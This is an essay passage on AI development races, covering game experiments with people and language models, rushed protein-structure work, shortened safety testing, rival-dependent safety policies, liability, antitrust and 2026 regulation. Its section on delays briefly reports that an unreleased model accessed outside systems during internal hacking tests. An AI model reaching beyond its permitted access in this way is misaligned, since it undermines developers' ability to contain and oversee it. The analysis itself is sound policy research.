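The evidence that falling behind makes people act less safely is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step further behind raised a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This estimate is barely statistically significant, and only when the analysis also accounts for the player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose it again.

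The experiment cannot show that competition made people less safe, because every participant had a rival and the same prize for beating it, with no comparison group working alone. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment also leaves out the harm to others that makes early deployment a public concern. Players had no reason to wait and see, since they could not learn from a rival's setback during the race. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, funded part of the work.

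### The same race between language models

A month later, in *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put language models in the same two-player race. People had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time in the first five rounds, while the models' rates varied widely.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
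| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but it did not respond to the race the way people did. The rival's last move best predicted the choices of both people and Claude Sonnet 5. The gap between the players mattered most for GPT-5-nano, and the maximum risk mattered most for two of the Gemini models. No single factor predicted GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. People also differed from one another much more than separate runs of the same model did.

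In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when it was leading and 33 per cent when it was last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the instructions gave it a strong preference for risk, it chose Unsafe more often in the lead (63 per cent) than in last place (50 per cent). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 per cent of the time in any position.

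These choices may not reflect an understanding of the race. Pham and colleagues found that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the race only 22 per cent of the time and calculated expected earnings correctly 17 per cent of the time. Its play also depended on the wording. When the letters P and Q replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe", changing the cover story altered its play by up to 34 percentage points if P meant safe, but had no effect if Q meant safe.

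This test did not cover the seven models in the table, which may understand the race better. Even so, a researcher's choice of model could make the AI companies in a simulation look reckless or careful. Pham and colleagues call their findings exploratory and limit them to the models and instructions they used.

A mathematical model of the game does not predict people's choices well either. Fernández Domingos and Han simulate a population in which more profitable strategies spread by imitation. When Pham and colleagues rebuilt this simulation, its main version predicted that unsafe play would fall from 98 per cent at a maximum risk of 60 per cent to 2 per cent at a maximum risk of 90 per cent, but people showed no such drop. The simulation fits people's behaviour best when players only weakly favour the more profitable strategies.

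### Rushed work in structural biology

How people play for small stakes over a few minutes may not predict how professionals behave when their careers depend on being first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied such professionals in structural biology, where scientists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit. Teams also deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public database that records how well each structure fits the experimental data. This measures quality regardless of how important or famous the work is.

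Hill and Stein used what was known about each protein beforehand to predict how many citations its structure would attract. They compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The more promising structures were 60 per cent more likely to be the subject of a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months sooner, and the resulting structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

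Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins were lower in quality only because those proteins are harder to work on. They compared scientists who competed to publish with publicly funded teams whose job was to deposit a wide variety of structures. The funded teams had less reason to race, since only about a fifth of their structures ever appeared in a journal, compared with more than four-fifths of the other scientists'. Quality fell much more steeply with a protein's importance among the scientists who competed to publish, whereas difficulty alone should have affected both groups equally.

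By this comparison, competition shortened work on the most promising structures by more than four months, or about 20 per cent, and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The true effect may be larger, because the publicly funded teams probably felt some competition too.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with 309 structural biologists. They told some to imagine a project that almost certainly had a rival, and others one that almost certainly did not. Those with a rival expected to finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for the others, and planned slightly fewer checks, with a quality score 3.4 per cent lower. A larger survey of 8,237 researchers found similar effects in most of the other fields it covered. Fewer than one in ten of the scientists contacted for the larger survey completed it, and people may not do what they say they would. But participants were assigned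 at random, so project difficulty cannot explain the differences between the groups.

Other teams often solved the same structure again, and the best later versions closed about three-quarters of the quality gap. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving work that racing had made worse.

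### How far biology resembles AI

The biologists rushed even though the penalty for losing was modest. Hill and Stein found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2025) that teams that lost a race received 21 per cent fewer citations. In the map of AI deployment, a head start worth that much (a k of about 0.56) causes a race only within a narrow range of risks.

The difference is probably that a biologist loses little by publishing a poor structure, whereas liability gives an AI developer a reason to hold back. The biology evidence therefore applies best to faults that cost a developer little, such as an unreliable feature that it can fix after release. It is much weaker evidence about a release that could bankrupt the company.

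The public's losses differ too. An imprecise protein structure may delay the design of a drug, but other scientists can replace it. An unsafe AI model could help a criminal attack a hospital, and some of the harm it causes would be irreversible.

Biologists also had no reason to let a rival go first, because the rival's publication would take the credit they were working for. The study therefore could not have found insufficient entry, even if competition often causes it in other industries. The North Sea oil records have the opposite limitation, since they mostly reflect the incentive to wait. An AI developer may have incentives both to go first and to wait, and neither case shows which would be stronger.

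### Shorter tests before release

Some of the most direct reports of racing in AI concern the time OpenAI allows for safety tests. Testers had six months with GPT-4 but only days with o3, which OpenAI was preparing to release in April 2025, according to The Decoder's summary of a Financial Times investigation, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. People involved said that the tests had become less thorough and that OpenAI wanted to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. The Financial Times spoke to eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025).

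Outside testers described similar limits. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received an early version of GPT-4.5 one week before its release. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time* reported that METR later had a relatively short time to test o3 and expected that more effort would have revealed stronger abilities. In the economic model, such short tests would mean a lower β.

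These reports are better evidence of haste than of its cause. OpenAI may have needed less time for each model because it had automated some tests or already knew more about similar models. A developer without rivals might also shorten a test that rarely found anything. The testers' statements about competitors are therefore the most useful part of the reports, but the testers are anonymous and may not have made the release decisions.

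OpenAI tested GPT-4 for half a year when it still seemed well ahead of its rivals, and the company's later tests were much shorter once rivals had caught up. This is consistent with a clear leader having more time than a developer with close competitors. But the comparison covers only one company at two dates, and much else about AI had changed between them.

### Safety rules that depend on rivals

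Companies have also written competition into their safety rules. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, which describes how it manages the most serious risks from its models. The clause allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The framework was still the foundation of OpenAI's approach in May 2026, according to OpenAI (2026), but by August the company was preparing a new version.

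The clause makes some sense for misuse, since a second model with similar weaknesses may add little danger. But each later developer can use the same argument, so a single careless release could weaken safeguards across the industry. The clause also makes it easier to release a dangerous model second than first, which gives a developer one more reason to let a rival release first.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that the February 2026 version dropped this commitment but did not lower any existing safeguards.

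The old commitment was weaker than many people believed. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that allowed exceptions. At first it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version applied whenever a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if rivals did not match them, but it now starts from looser requirements and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do, or if it has a clear lead.

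Anthropic told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reported. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if "competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had little to do with rivals. The company had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. It also doubted that any company could meet the strictest requirements alone. One published security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible" for anyone to meet. A company without competitors would have faced these problems too, though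 it could have taken more time to solve them.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace and careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. In Li Gan's race scenario, however, one developer's restraint lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 per cent, even though its two rivals continue. Anthropic's argument holds only if its position as a leading developer reduces the danger by more than its own models add. That may be true, but the company has a commercial interest in believing it.

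The policy also describes when Anthropic would delay. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model that could do the work of large teams of top researchers, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or until it loses its lead. If all its competitors with such models have strong safeguards, it will delay as needed to match them. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause but does not promise one. These rules resemble the economic models, in which a firm waits if it is far ahead or expects its rivals to wait too.

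Anthropic wrote that, as of July 2026, it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it would have to pause while careless rivals went ahead. The change is good evidence that a leading developer expects competition to put cautious developers at a disadvantage, but it is not evidence that Anthropic had released a model it would otherwise have held back.

### Delays and pauses

Developers also sometimes hold back. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during internal tests of its hacking abilities, and the company wanted to strengthen its safeguards before continuing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

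This was a pause in training, so it does not directly show how OpenAI chooses release dates. But it reveals a gap in the economic model, which assumes that an unsafe AI model can do harm only after deployment. If an AI model can reach outside systems during a test, delaying its release to test it also carries risk.

In a clearer case, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Reuters, the company had planned to release the model in October, but the model fell short of its standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Competition evidently did not force OpenAI to release every model it had built. But the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision may have delayed it only briefly.

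A developer can also compromise by releasing a model to a few customers first. Such a release limits the harm a fault can do, but it may also serve commercial purposes, as OpenAI's early release of GPT-4 to a few favoured companies probably did. A staged release is therefore not always a sign of caution.

Holding back a faulty model may simply be good business, because angry customers and lawsuits can cost more than a month's lost sales. A single owner of all the AI companies might have made the same choice or waited longer. The delays show that racing has limits, but the other releases may still have come at the wrong time.

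In each of these cases, OpenAI was responding to problems with its own models, not waiting for a rival to release one first. The evidence for insufficient entry in AI is therefore limited and comes mainly from economic theory and other industries. Insufficient entry could still be common, because a company that waits for a rival has no reason to announce it and can describe the delay as extra testing, which may be partly true.

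### Whether customers reward safety

Competition might also make AI safer. Anthropic calls this a "race to the top", in which companies have an incentive to improve their safeguards. It hoped that publishing its own policy would encourage others to do the same. Customers and skilled staff may prefer a developer they can trust, and rivals then have to catch up.

Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted safety policies broadly similar to its own within months, and that some companies have added similar filters against biological weapons. By early 2026, 11 other companies had published such policies, according to Williams and Freund. But Meta took about 17 months to follow. Laws in California, New York and the European Union now require leading developers to publish safety policies, so competition cannot fully explain the later ones.

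Developers may also copy a policy that doesn't win them customers. But a business that buys an AI agent will notice if the agent deletes files or leaks a password, and can move its work to another provider. In the economic model, the threat of losing customers works like a higher L, because the developer loses more when its AI model proves unsafe. This threat encourages developers to test for the faults that customers can see.

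The incentive is much weaker for harm to other people. A company that uses a chatbot to answer emails gains nothing directly if the same chatbot refuses to help a stranger make a weapon. The company may prefer a model with fewer safeguards if the safeguards sometimes block legitimate requests. Customers would also need to know which model is safer. If Anthropic could not tell whether its own models had crossed a danger threshold, its customers probably cannot compare the safety of those models with that of a rival's.

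How well a race to the top works also depends on what the safety measures cost. Anthropic introduced its current safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at what it calls a reasonable cost, without waiting for others. It now promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguard that works much better than its own and costs no more to introduce, but it will not necessarily delay a release to do so. Such a race can spread cheap improvements, but Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment suggests that it is much less effective when safety requires giving up months of sales, even at the company that did most to promote the idea.

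The experiment with paired players gives some reason for hope, since players who copied a rival's Unsafe moves also tended to copy the rival's Safe ones. Companies that imitate each other could likewise spread caution or carelessness. But the players saw each other's choices after every round, whereas an AI company rarely knows how carefully its rivals have tested their models.

### What would reveal the effect of competition

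To show that competition changed a release date, we would need to know when the company would have released the model without rivals. Public records almost never contain this. Every leading developer has rivals, and outsiders usually learn about a model only when it comes out. A company may release a model quickly because it fears a competitor or because it thinks the model is safe, and it may wait out of caution, because of a technical problem, or in the hope of learning from someone else's mistakes.

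Companies' own explanations are not reliable enough to establish whether competition drove their decisions. A company can blame competitors to excuse weakening its safety rules, or cite safety to make a delay sound better. Its safety rules can also discourage honesty. Williams and Freund note that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have led to expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare it.

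Internal records would be much more informative. For each model, researchers would need to know when it was ready, when the company planned to release it and how that plan changed. They would also need the company's risk estimates from before and after testing, including for models it never released. Expected profits and liabilities would help them work out what a single owner would have done.

Unexpected events could then help show whether companies are racing or waiting to learn from each other. If they are racing, a rival's surprisingly strong new model, like DeepSeek's in January 2025, would probably lead them to bring forward planned releases and cut the remaining tests, especially for products that compete directly with it. If they are waiting to learn, they would probably delay when they expect a rival to release a similar model soon, then go ahead or cancel depending on how the rival's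 model performs. A public failure would probably have the largest effect on companies whose models are likely to share the flaw.

There are only about a dozen leading developers, so a few such events would not give precise estimates. A company might also bring a release forward for publicity without skipping any tests, so researchers would need test records as well as release dates. Structural biology had thousands of projects, an objective measure of quality and a group of scientists with less reason to race. AI has no close equivalent of that group, although publicly funded developers might serve as one if they built comparable models.

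New experiments would be easier to arrange. Researchers could repeat the paired race with some participants working alone, which would show whether having a rival makes people act less safely. They could also let a player who waits see whether the other player's technology fails, and vary how much of the prize goes to whoever deploys first. Such an experiment could produce both races and stand-offs, and test whether people switch between them at the points the economic models predict.

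## Policies that change the incentive to deploy early or to wait

If a developer pays too little for the harm its model causes, a government can raise its liability. But competition is a separate reason to intervene, because two firms with the right liability may still race each other for the head start, as in the earlier example with a risk of 52 per cent.

Choi and colleagues recommend that a government first set liability so that the firms' joint interest matches society's, and then reduce the advantage of going first and the similarity between rival models. Where that is not enough, they favour direct regulation of risky releases. This advice addresses only the race to deploy, and assumes that an unsafe model would do so much damage that neither firm should deploy early. If early deployment would benefit society, some of these policies would do harm by giving firms more reason to wait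 for each other.

### Disagreement about the risk

Guerreiro and colleagues also favour direct regulation, but for a reason unrelated to competition. Their model has only one developer, which may believe that its AI model is safer than the regulator thinks. If the two agreed about the risk, making the developer pay for any damage would be enough. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it deploys too soon.

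For example, suppose that a liability of 1 would align a realistic developer with society, testing catches nine in ten unsafe models, and the two periods count equally. The regulator puts a model's risk at 60 per cent, so it wants the developer to test first. A developer that puts the risk at 30 per cent will deploy at once unless its liability is at least 2.6. But if the regulator imposed that liability on everyone, realistic developers would delay any model with a risk above 30 per cent, although society is better off with immediate release up to a risk of about 53 per cent.

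The regulator could instead charge each developer in advance, and charge optimists more. But it would need to know what each developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose two-stage approval, with a controlled trial before a risky model's full release. The regulator relies on its own estimate of the risk and on the trial's results, so a developer gains nothing by hiding its beliefs.

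The best size for the trial depends on how much the information is worth compared with the harm to each extra test user. Suppose that a trial covering 10 per cent of the population is certain to reveal the risk, and that in smaller trials the chance of revealing it rises with the square root of the number of users. If the regulator expects the future gain per person to be one-tenth of the loss per test user, the best trial covers 2.5 per cent of the population and has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the risk. An optimistic developer that puts the ratio at one-fifth would choose a trial four times as large.

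This argument judges outcomes by the regulator's beliefs. A regulator that is too pessimistic will block useful models, and Guerreiro and colleagues accept that liability works better when developers know much more about the risks than the regulator does and disagreement is limited. If everyone agreed about the risks, their case for requiring approval would largely depend on whether developers could pay for the damage. Rivals could still race, though, because each would want the head start.

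### What each policy changes

The next table shows how eight policies affect the two distortions. As before, L is the developer's liability, k is the market share that an early deployer keeps, and ρ is the correlation between the safety of rival models.

| Policy | What it changes | Race to the bottom | Insufficient entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher liability | L rises | Less likely for a given model, but possible for safer ones | Can cause it or end it, depending on the risk |
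| Data portability and interoperability | k falls | Less likely | More likely |
| Open weights | k falls, ρ may rise, and nobody can withdraw the model | Usually less likely | More likely |
| Public computing power | ρ falls if new developers use different methods | Less likely | Less likely |
| Shared test results | Tests catch more unsafe models | Easier to avoid | Less likely, because waiting becomes the better choice |
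| Approval before deployment | The regulator controls the release date | Prevents it | No help |
| Common limit on pace | All developers slow down together | Prevents it if every rival is covered | No help |
| Payment for supervised trials | Going first costs less | More likely if it also rewards full releases | Less likely |

### Raising liability to offset a head start

A government could try to stop a race by setting liability above the level that aligns the pair of firms with society. In the first racing example, where the tests are perfect and that level is 1, a liability of about 1.54 would make both firms wait whenever the risk is above 50 per cent, as society wants. Both would still deploy early when the risk is below about 45 per cent, and between 45 and 50 per cent they might do either.

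The extra liability works because it offsets the incentive to deploy early for a head start. To calculate it, however, the government would need to know k and ρ, which are not in the aligning formula. It would also have to set a lower liability for a developer without rivals, because a monopolist facing a liability of 1.54 would wait too often.

Collecting payment for damage is harder still. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making a developer pay for the actual damage fails if it never pays more than its revenue, even when everyone agrees about the risk. Compulsory insurance or payment in advance would work better, since the developer pays before a disaster can bankrupt it. But major insurers have recently tried to exclude AI-related liabilities from the policies they sell to companies.

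Liability should also depend on the benefits to others. *Regulation with experimentation* compares liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation when people learn about a product's risks over time. It recommends using liability to discourage excessive experiments that benefit others little, and shielding activities from liability when they benefit others a lot. The aligning formula likewise sets a lower liability when consumers benefit more.

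### Reducing the advantage of going first

Data portability would let people take their files, instructions and past conversations to another AI assistant. Interoperability would let the other software they use work with either assistant. Both make switching easier and so reduce k.

How far k should fall depends on how good the tests are. The next table assumes a risk of 60 per cent, perfectly correlated models, and L and δ equal to 1. The pair does best by deploying early if the tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe models, and by waiting if the tests catch 90 per cent.

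| Early deployer's share, k | Tests catch 75% | Tests catch 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | Both deploy | Both deploy: race |
| 0.70 | One deploys, at no cost to the pair | Both wait |
| 0.55 | Neither deploys: insufficient entry | Both wait |

Reducing k from 0.90 to 0.70 ends the race without creating a new problem, provided the firms can settle who goes first when the tests are weaker. Reducing it to 0.55 also ends the race, but then neither firm is willing to go first when early deployment is the better choice. A regulator that cannot measure k or test quality could easily reduce k too much. Since k may already be close to one half for chatbots, portability seems more useful for personal agents, which are harder to replace.

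Choi and colleagues also suggest public support for open-weight models, because cheap alternatives make it harder for an early leader to keep its customers. But if many developers adapt the same published model, they all inherit its flaws, which raises ρ.

Suppose again that the risk is 60 per cent and the tests catch 75 per cent of unsafe models. At first, k is 0.90 and the correlation is 0.5. Both firms deploy early, which is best for the pair. If open weights lower k to 0.55 without changing the correlation, both may still deploy early. If the correlation also rises to 0.9, neither firm deploys early, and each firm's expected payoff is 0.08 instead of the 0.11 it would earn if both did.

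Publishing a model's weights also means that nobody can withdraw the model if it proves unsafe. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, complete sharing of research slows the race, but publishing weights shares far less than that.

Public computing power avoids part of this conflict. Choi and colleagues recommend programmes such as the National AI Research Resource, which gives American academics access to computing power and data. Researchers who train their own models with different methods would lower the correlation ρ, which generally weakens both distortions. If they adapted existing models instead, the programme would do little to reduce shared flaws. Because training a leading model is expensive, the programme could also take years to affect the models that most people use.

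### Sharing test results

Sharing test results can make waiting safer for both firms. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma with an imperfect test, each firm earned 0.143 if both waited and 0.16 if it deployed alone. If the firms pooled their results and released nothing unless both models had passed, each would earn 0.197 if both waited, so neither would want to deploy alone. Pooling would therefore turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which both deploying is still an equilibrium because a firm that waits while the other deploys earns only 0.04.

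The firms would need an outsider to verify the results. When models share most of their flaws, a firm could falsely report that its own model had failed, wait for its rival to give up, and then take the whole market.

Sharing may also change how much firms investigate. Figueroa and colleagues extend their model, in which findings of harm are public, to two firms that compete for an entire market. In their numerical example, a firm without a rival spends 47.5 per cent of its resources on research into harm. Two rivals spend nothing on such research if the firm that spends more on development is very likely to win. If luck matters more, each may spend 29 per cent. Each rival then does less of this research than a single firm would, but the chance that at least one finds the harm, and the public learns of it, is slightly higher, at about 50 per cent.

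Figueroa and colleagues also find that a regulator that decides correctly about a product can remove the firm's reason to investigate it. If the regulator would allow a product whose harm is unknown, proof of harm can only bring the firm a fine. If the regulator would ban such a product, the firm could save it by proving that the harm is tolerable. But the fines that motivate the regulator to investigate enough would take the firm's whole profit, so the firm would still gain nothing from investigating.

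One solution is to ban products whose harm is unknown but limit the fine when a firm reveals a tolerable harm. In an example with a product worth 2 to society before counting harm, this policy is worthwhile only when the expected harm is somewhere above 1.5, and the best expected fine is then roughly half the firm's profit. High penalties can therefore conflict with a policy of making firms publish what they find. The conflict may be weaker for AI because developers can often fix the flaws they find, whereas Figueroa and colleagues focus on products that firms cannot easily modify.

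### Approval and paid trials

Requiring approval before deployment removes the race, because a firm cannot rush to release a model without permission. It also removes the fear of missing out if rivals face the same rule. But it does not make a reluctant firm go first, and the cost of applying can keep small developers out.

Approval also works poorly if pre-release tests miss most serious faults, because the regulator will either approve unsafe models or refuse safe ones. *Regulation with experimentation* concludes that authorisation should be lenient wherever governments use it. Leniency makes more sense if the regulator can later withdraw the product, and less if the first failure could be catastrophic.

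A supervised trial can provide better information at a lower cost than full deployment. In the earlier stand-off between firms with perfectly correlated models, suppose one firm releases its model to 10 per cent of users, which limits the harm to a tenth and is enough to show whether both models are safe. With the earlier values of C = 2 and D = 3, the options have these values for society:

| Option | Value to society |
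|---|---|
| Both firms wait and keep their test results secret | 0.41 |
| Deploy early to everyone | 0.60 |
| Both firms wait and pool their test results | 1.09 |
| Trial with 10% of users, then release if safe | 1.14 |

The firm that runs the trial loses 0.02 on average, so a small payment would cover its loss. Paying a firm to deploy to everyone would cost more: at least 0.049 to make one firm go first. If both firms could take the same offer, a payment above 0.08 would bring both into the market. A government should therefore pay for the trial and keep control of the full release, because otherwise the firms might go from both waiting to racing each other to deploy.

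Regulators already run similar trials in other industries. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the regulatory sandboxes that the UK Financial Conduct Authority introduced in 2015, in which companies test new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted the approach, and the United States and Germany use it for self-driving cars. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model, partly to learn about its risks, so developers may sometimes choose a limited release without being required or paid to.

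Trials are less useful for harms that depend on who uses a model or that take a long time to appear. Criminals are unlikely to join a supervised trial, and a few months may be too short to show whether students are losing a skill. The calculation above also fails if one user can do as much damage as a million users.

A limit on pace that applies to all developers takes effect earlier than an approval requirement, because it covers development as well as release. This matters for shared hazards, since a model can do damage before its developer sells it. But the limit doesn't give firms a reason to share what they learn, and it doesn't lead a developer that is already waiting for a rival to deploy sooner.

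### When an agreement to slow down breaks competition law

Competition law restricts rivals' ability to avoid a race by agreeing to wait. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that a court could treat joint commitments to slow development as agreements to restrict output or slow innovation. A safety motive may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, and rejected its argument that competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

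The legal risk depends on what the companies agree to do. They can usually warn each other about a new attack or share a way of testing for it. In 2014 the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce US competition law, said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise concerns. Stopping a race would take an agreement on the pace of development, the capabilities of models or their release dates. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may coordinate on these.

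A company may still decide on its own to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh show that two firms can sometimes hold back without an agreement if each can see what the other is doing. But plans for unreleased models are among the most sensitive information competitors could exchange. Independent evaluators could reduce this problem by publishing evidence that a company has slowed down, without revealing how its next model works.

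Companies have had little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the outgoing Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on such collaboration in December 2024, and the Trump administration had not replaced them by July 2026. Anthropic gave a consortium of companies access to Mythos in a restricted release, and one analysis that aicentral cites argued that even this arrangement could violate section 1 of the Sherman Act.

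On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. Miller (2026) reports in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked for a waiver to let them discuss joint limits on pace. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Nine days later, Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) described a lawsuit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers.

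Reports disagree about how much antitrust protection the companies want. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as a narrow waiver for safety measures, while Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* says that AI companies asked for a broad exemption. There are also more limited options. Companies can ask the Department of Justice whether it would object to a planned collaboration. Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, though Holland & Knight says the act offers only partial protection. Another proposal, reported by aicentral, would protect research collaborations with a market share below 25 per cent, but this might exclude the leading developers, whose agreement matters most.

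Officials from both parties doubt that a special antitrust exemption is necessary. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Department of Justice's antitrust division, argued that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products. His argument holds for many faults a company can fix in its own model, but it is less convincing when each company would like to wait but expects to lose its customers if it waits alone. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether a joint slowdown was ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

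An exemption from competition law that let companies agree on release dates would solve only part of the problem. The companies would choose dates that maximise their joint profit, which serves the public only if their liability is set correctly. Regular talks about release dates could also make it easier for them to agree on prices. A safer exemption would cover only specific limits that a public authority had approved, and would expire unless the authority renewed it. If the law limited every developer's pace, the companies would not need to agree on one.

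### Laws, accords and proposals in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act is the most developed example of the direct regulation that Choi and colleagues recommend. It bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classifies as high-risk, and provides for sandboxes. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed many of the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay gives companies more time to comply, but it also postpones rules that would bind competitors equally. The sandboxes are the part of the Act most likely to help with insufficient entry, because they are the closest to a supervised trial.

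The United States has a less formal system. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concluded that the country now had a licensing system in practice.

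Government testers might find faults that a developer missed, and a delay that applied to everyone would reduce the pressure to deploy first. But companies cannot rely on equal treatment if the rules are secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the White House's AI framework, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was still refusing to release details. A developer that doesn't know whether its rival will face the same delay still has reason to fear missing out. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, says any attempt to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosures and judicial review.

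Congress was considering three major proposals in early December, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by Transformer. They differ in how much they would change developers' incentives:

- The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so its effect on a race would depend on how often the regulator blocked a model.
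- The MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which would prevent a race between the developers it covered.
- The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies, make developers liable for unintended actions that harm others, and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow. It therefore combines a higher L with a common limit on pace, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

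The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September, is much weaker. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Nobody can legally enforce the companies' promises.

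The accord might improve tests, but Li Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged because each company can still go as fast as it likes. In Li Gan's scenario, if every developer raised the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the chance of catastrophe in a race would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) went further by proposing a law instead of relying on voluntary promises. The law would require risk assessments, outside tests and evaluators inside companies, and it would let the government block risky training. It would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

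These waits would limit the advantage of building a better model first, as long as the law covered every leading developer. If four such models appeared during the 18-month race in Li Gan's scenario, the waits would add 8 to 12 months. In that scenario, a shared slowdown of 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 per cent, although the developers slow down steadily instead of pausing between models. The plan would have less effect on ordinary products, where companies race more to win customers than to build the next model.

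The American proposals mostly try to stop developers from moving too fast. As reported, none of them pays a developer to run a trial that its rivals could learn from. Slowing deployment is a reasonable priority for catastrophic risks, where society may prefer both firms to wait. But it could be a mistake for useful models with limited harms, because new approval costs would give companies another reason to let a rival go first.

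### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competition. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption sounded like "moat-digging". Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse. PYMNTS reports that some smaller technology companies also worry that the exemption would strengthen the largest ones.

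The danger is greatest when companies write the rules. As aicentral points out, a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it. The signatories of the White House accord agreed to meet regularly to develop industry standards, which the government might later turn into law. Other developers would have to meet standards written by their competitors.

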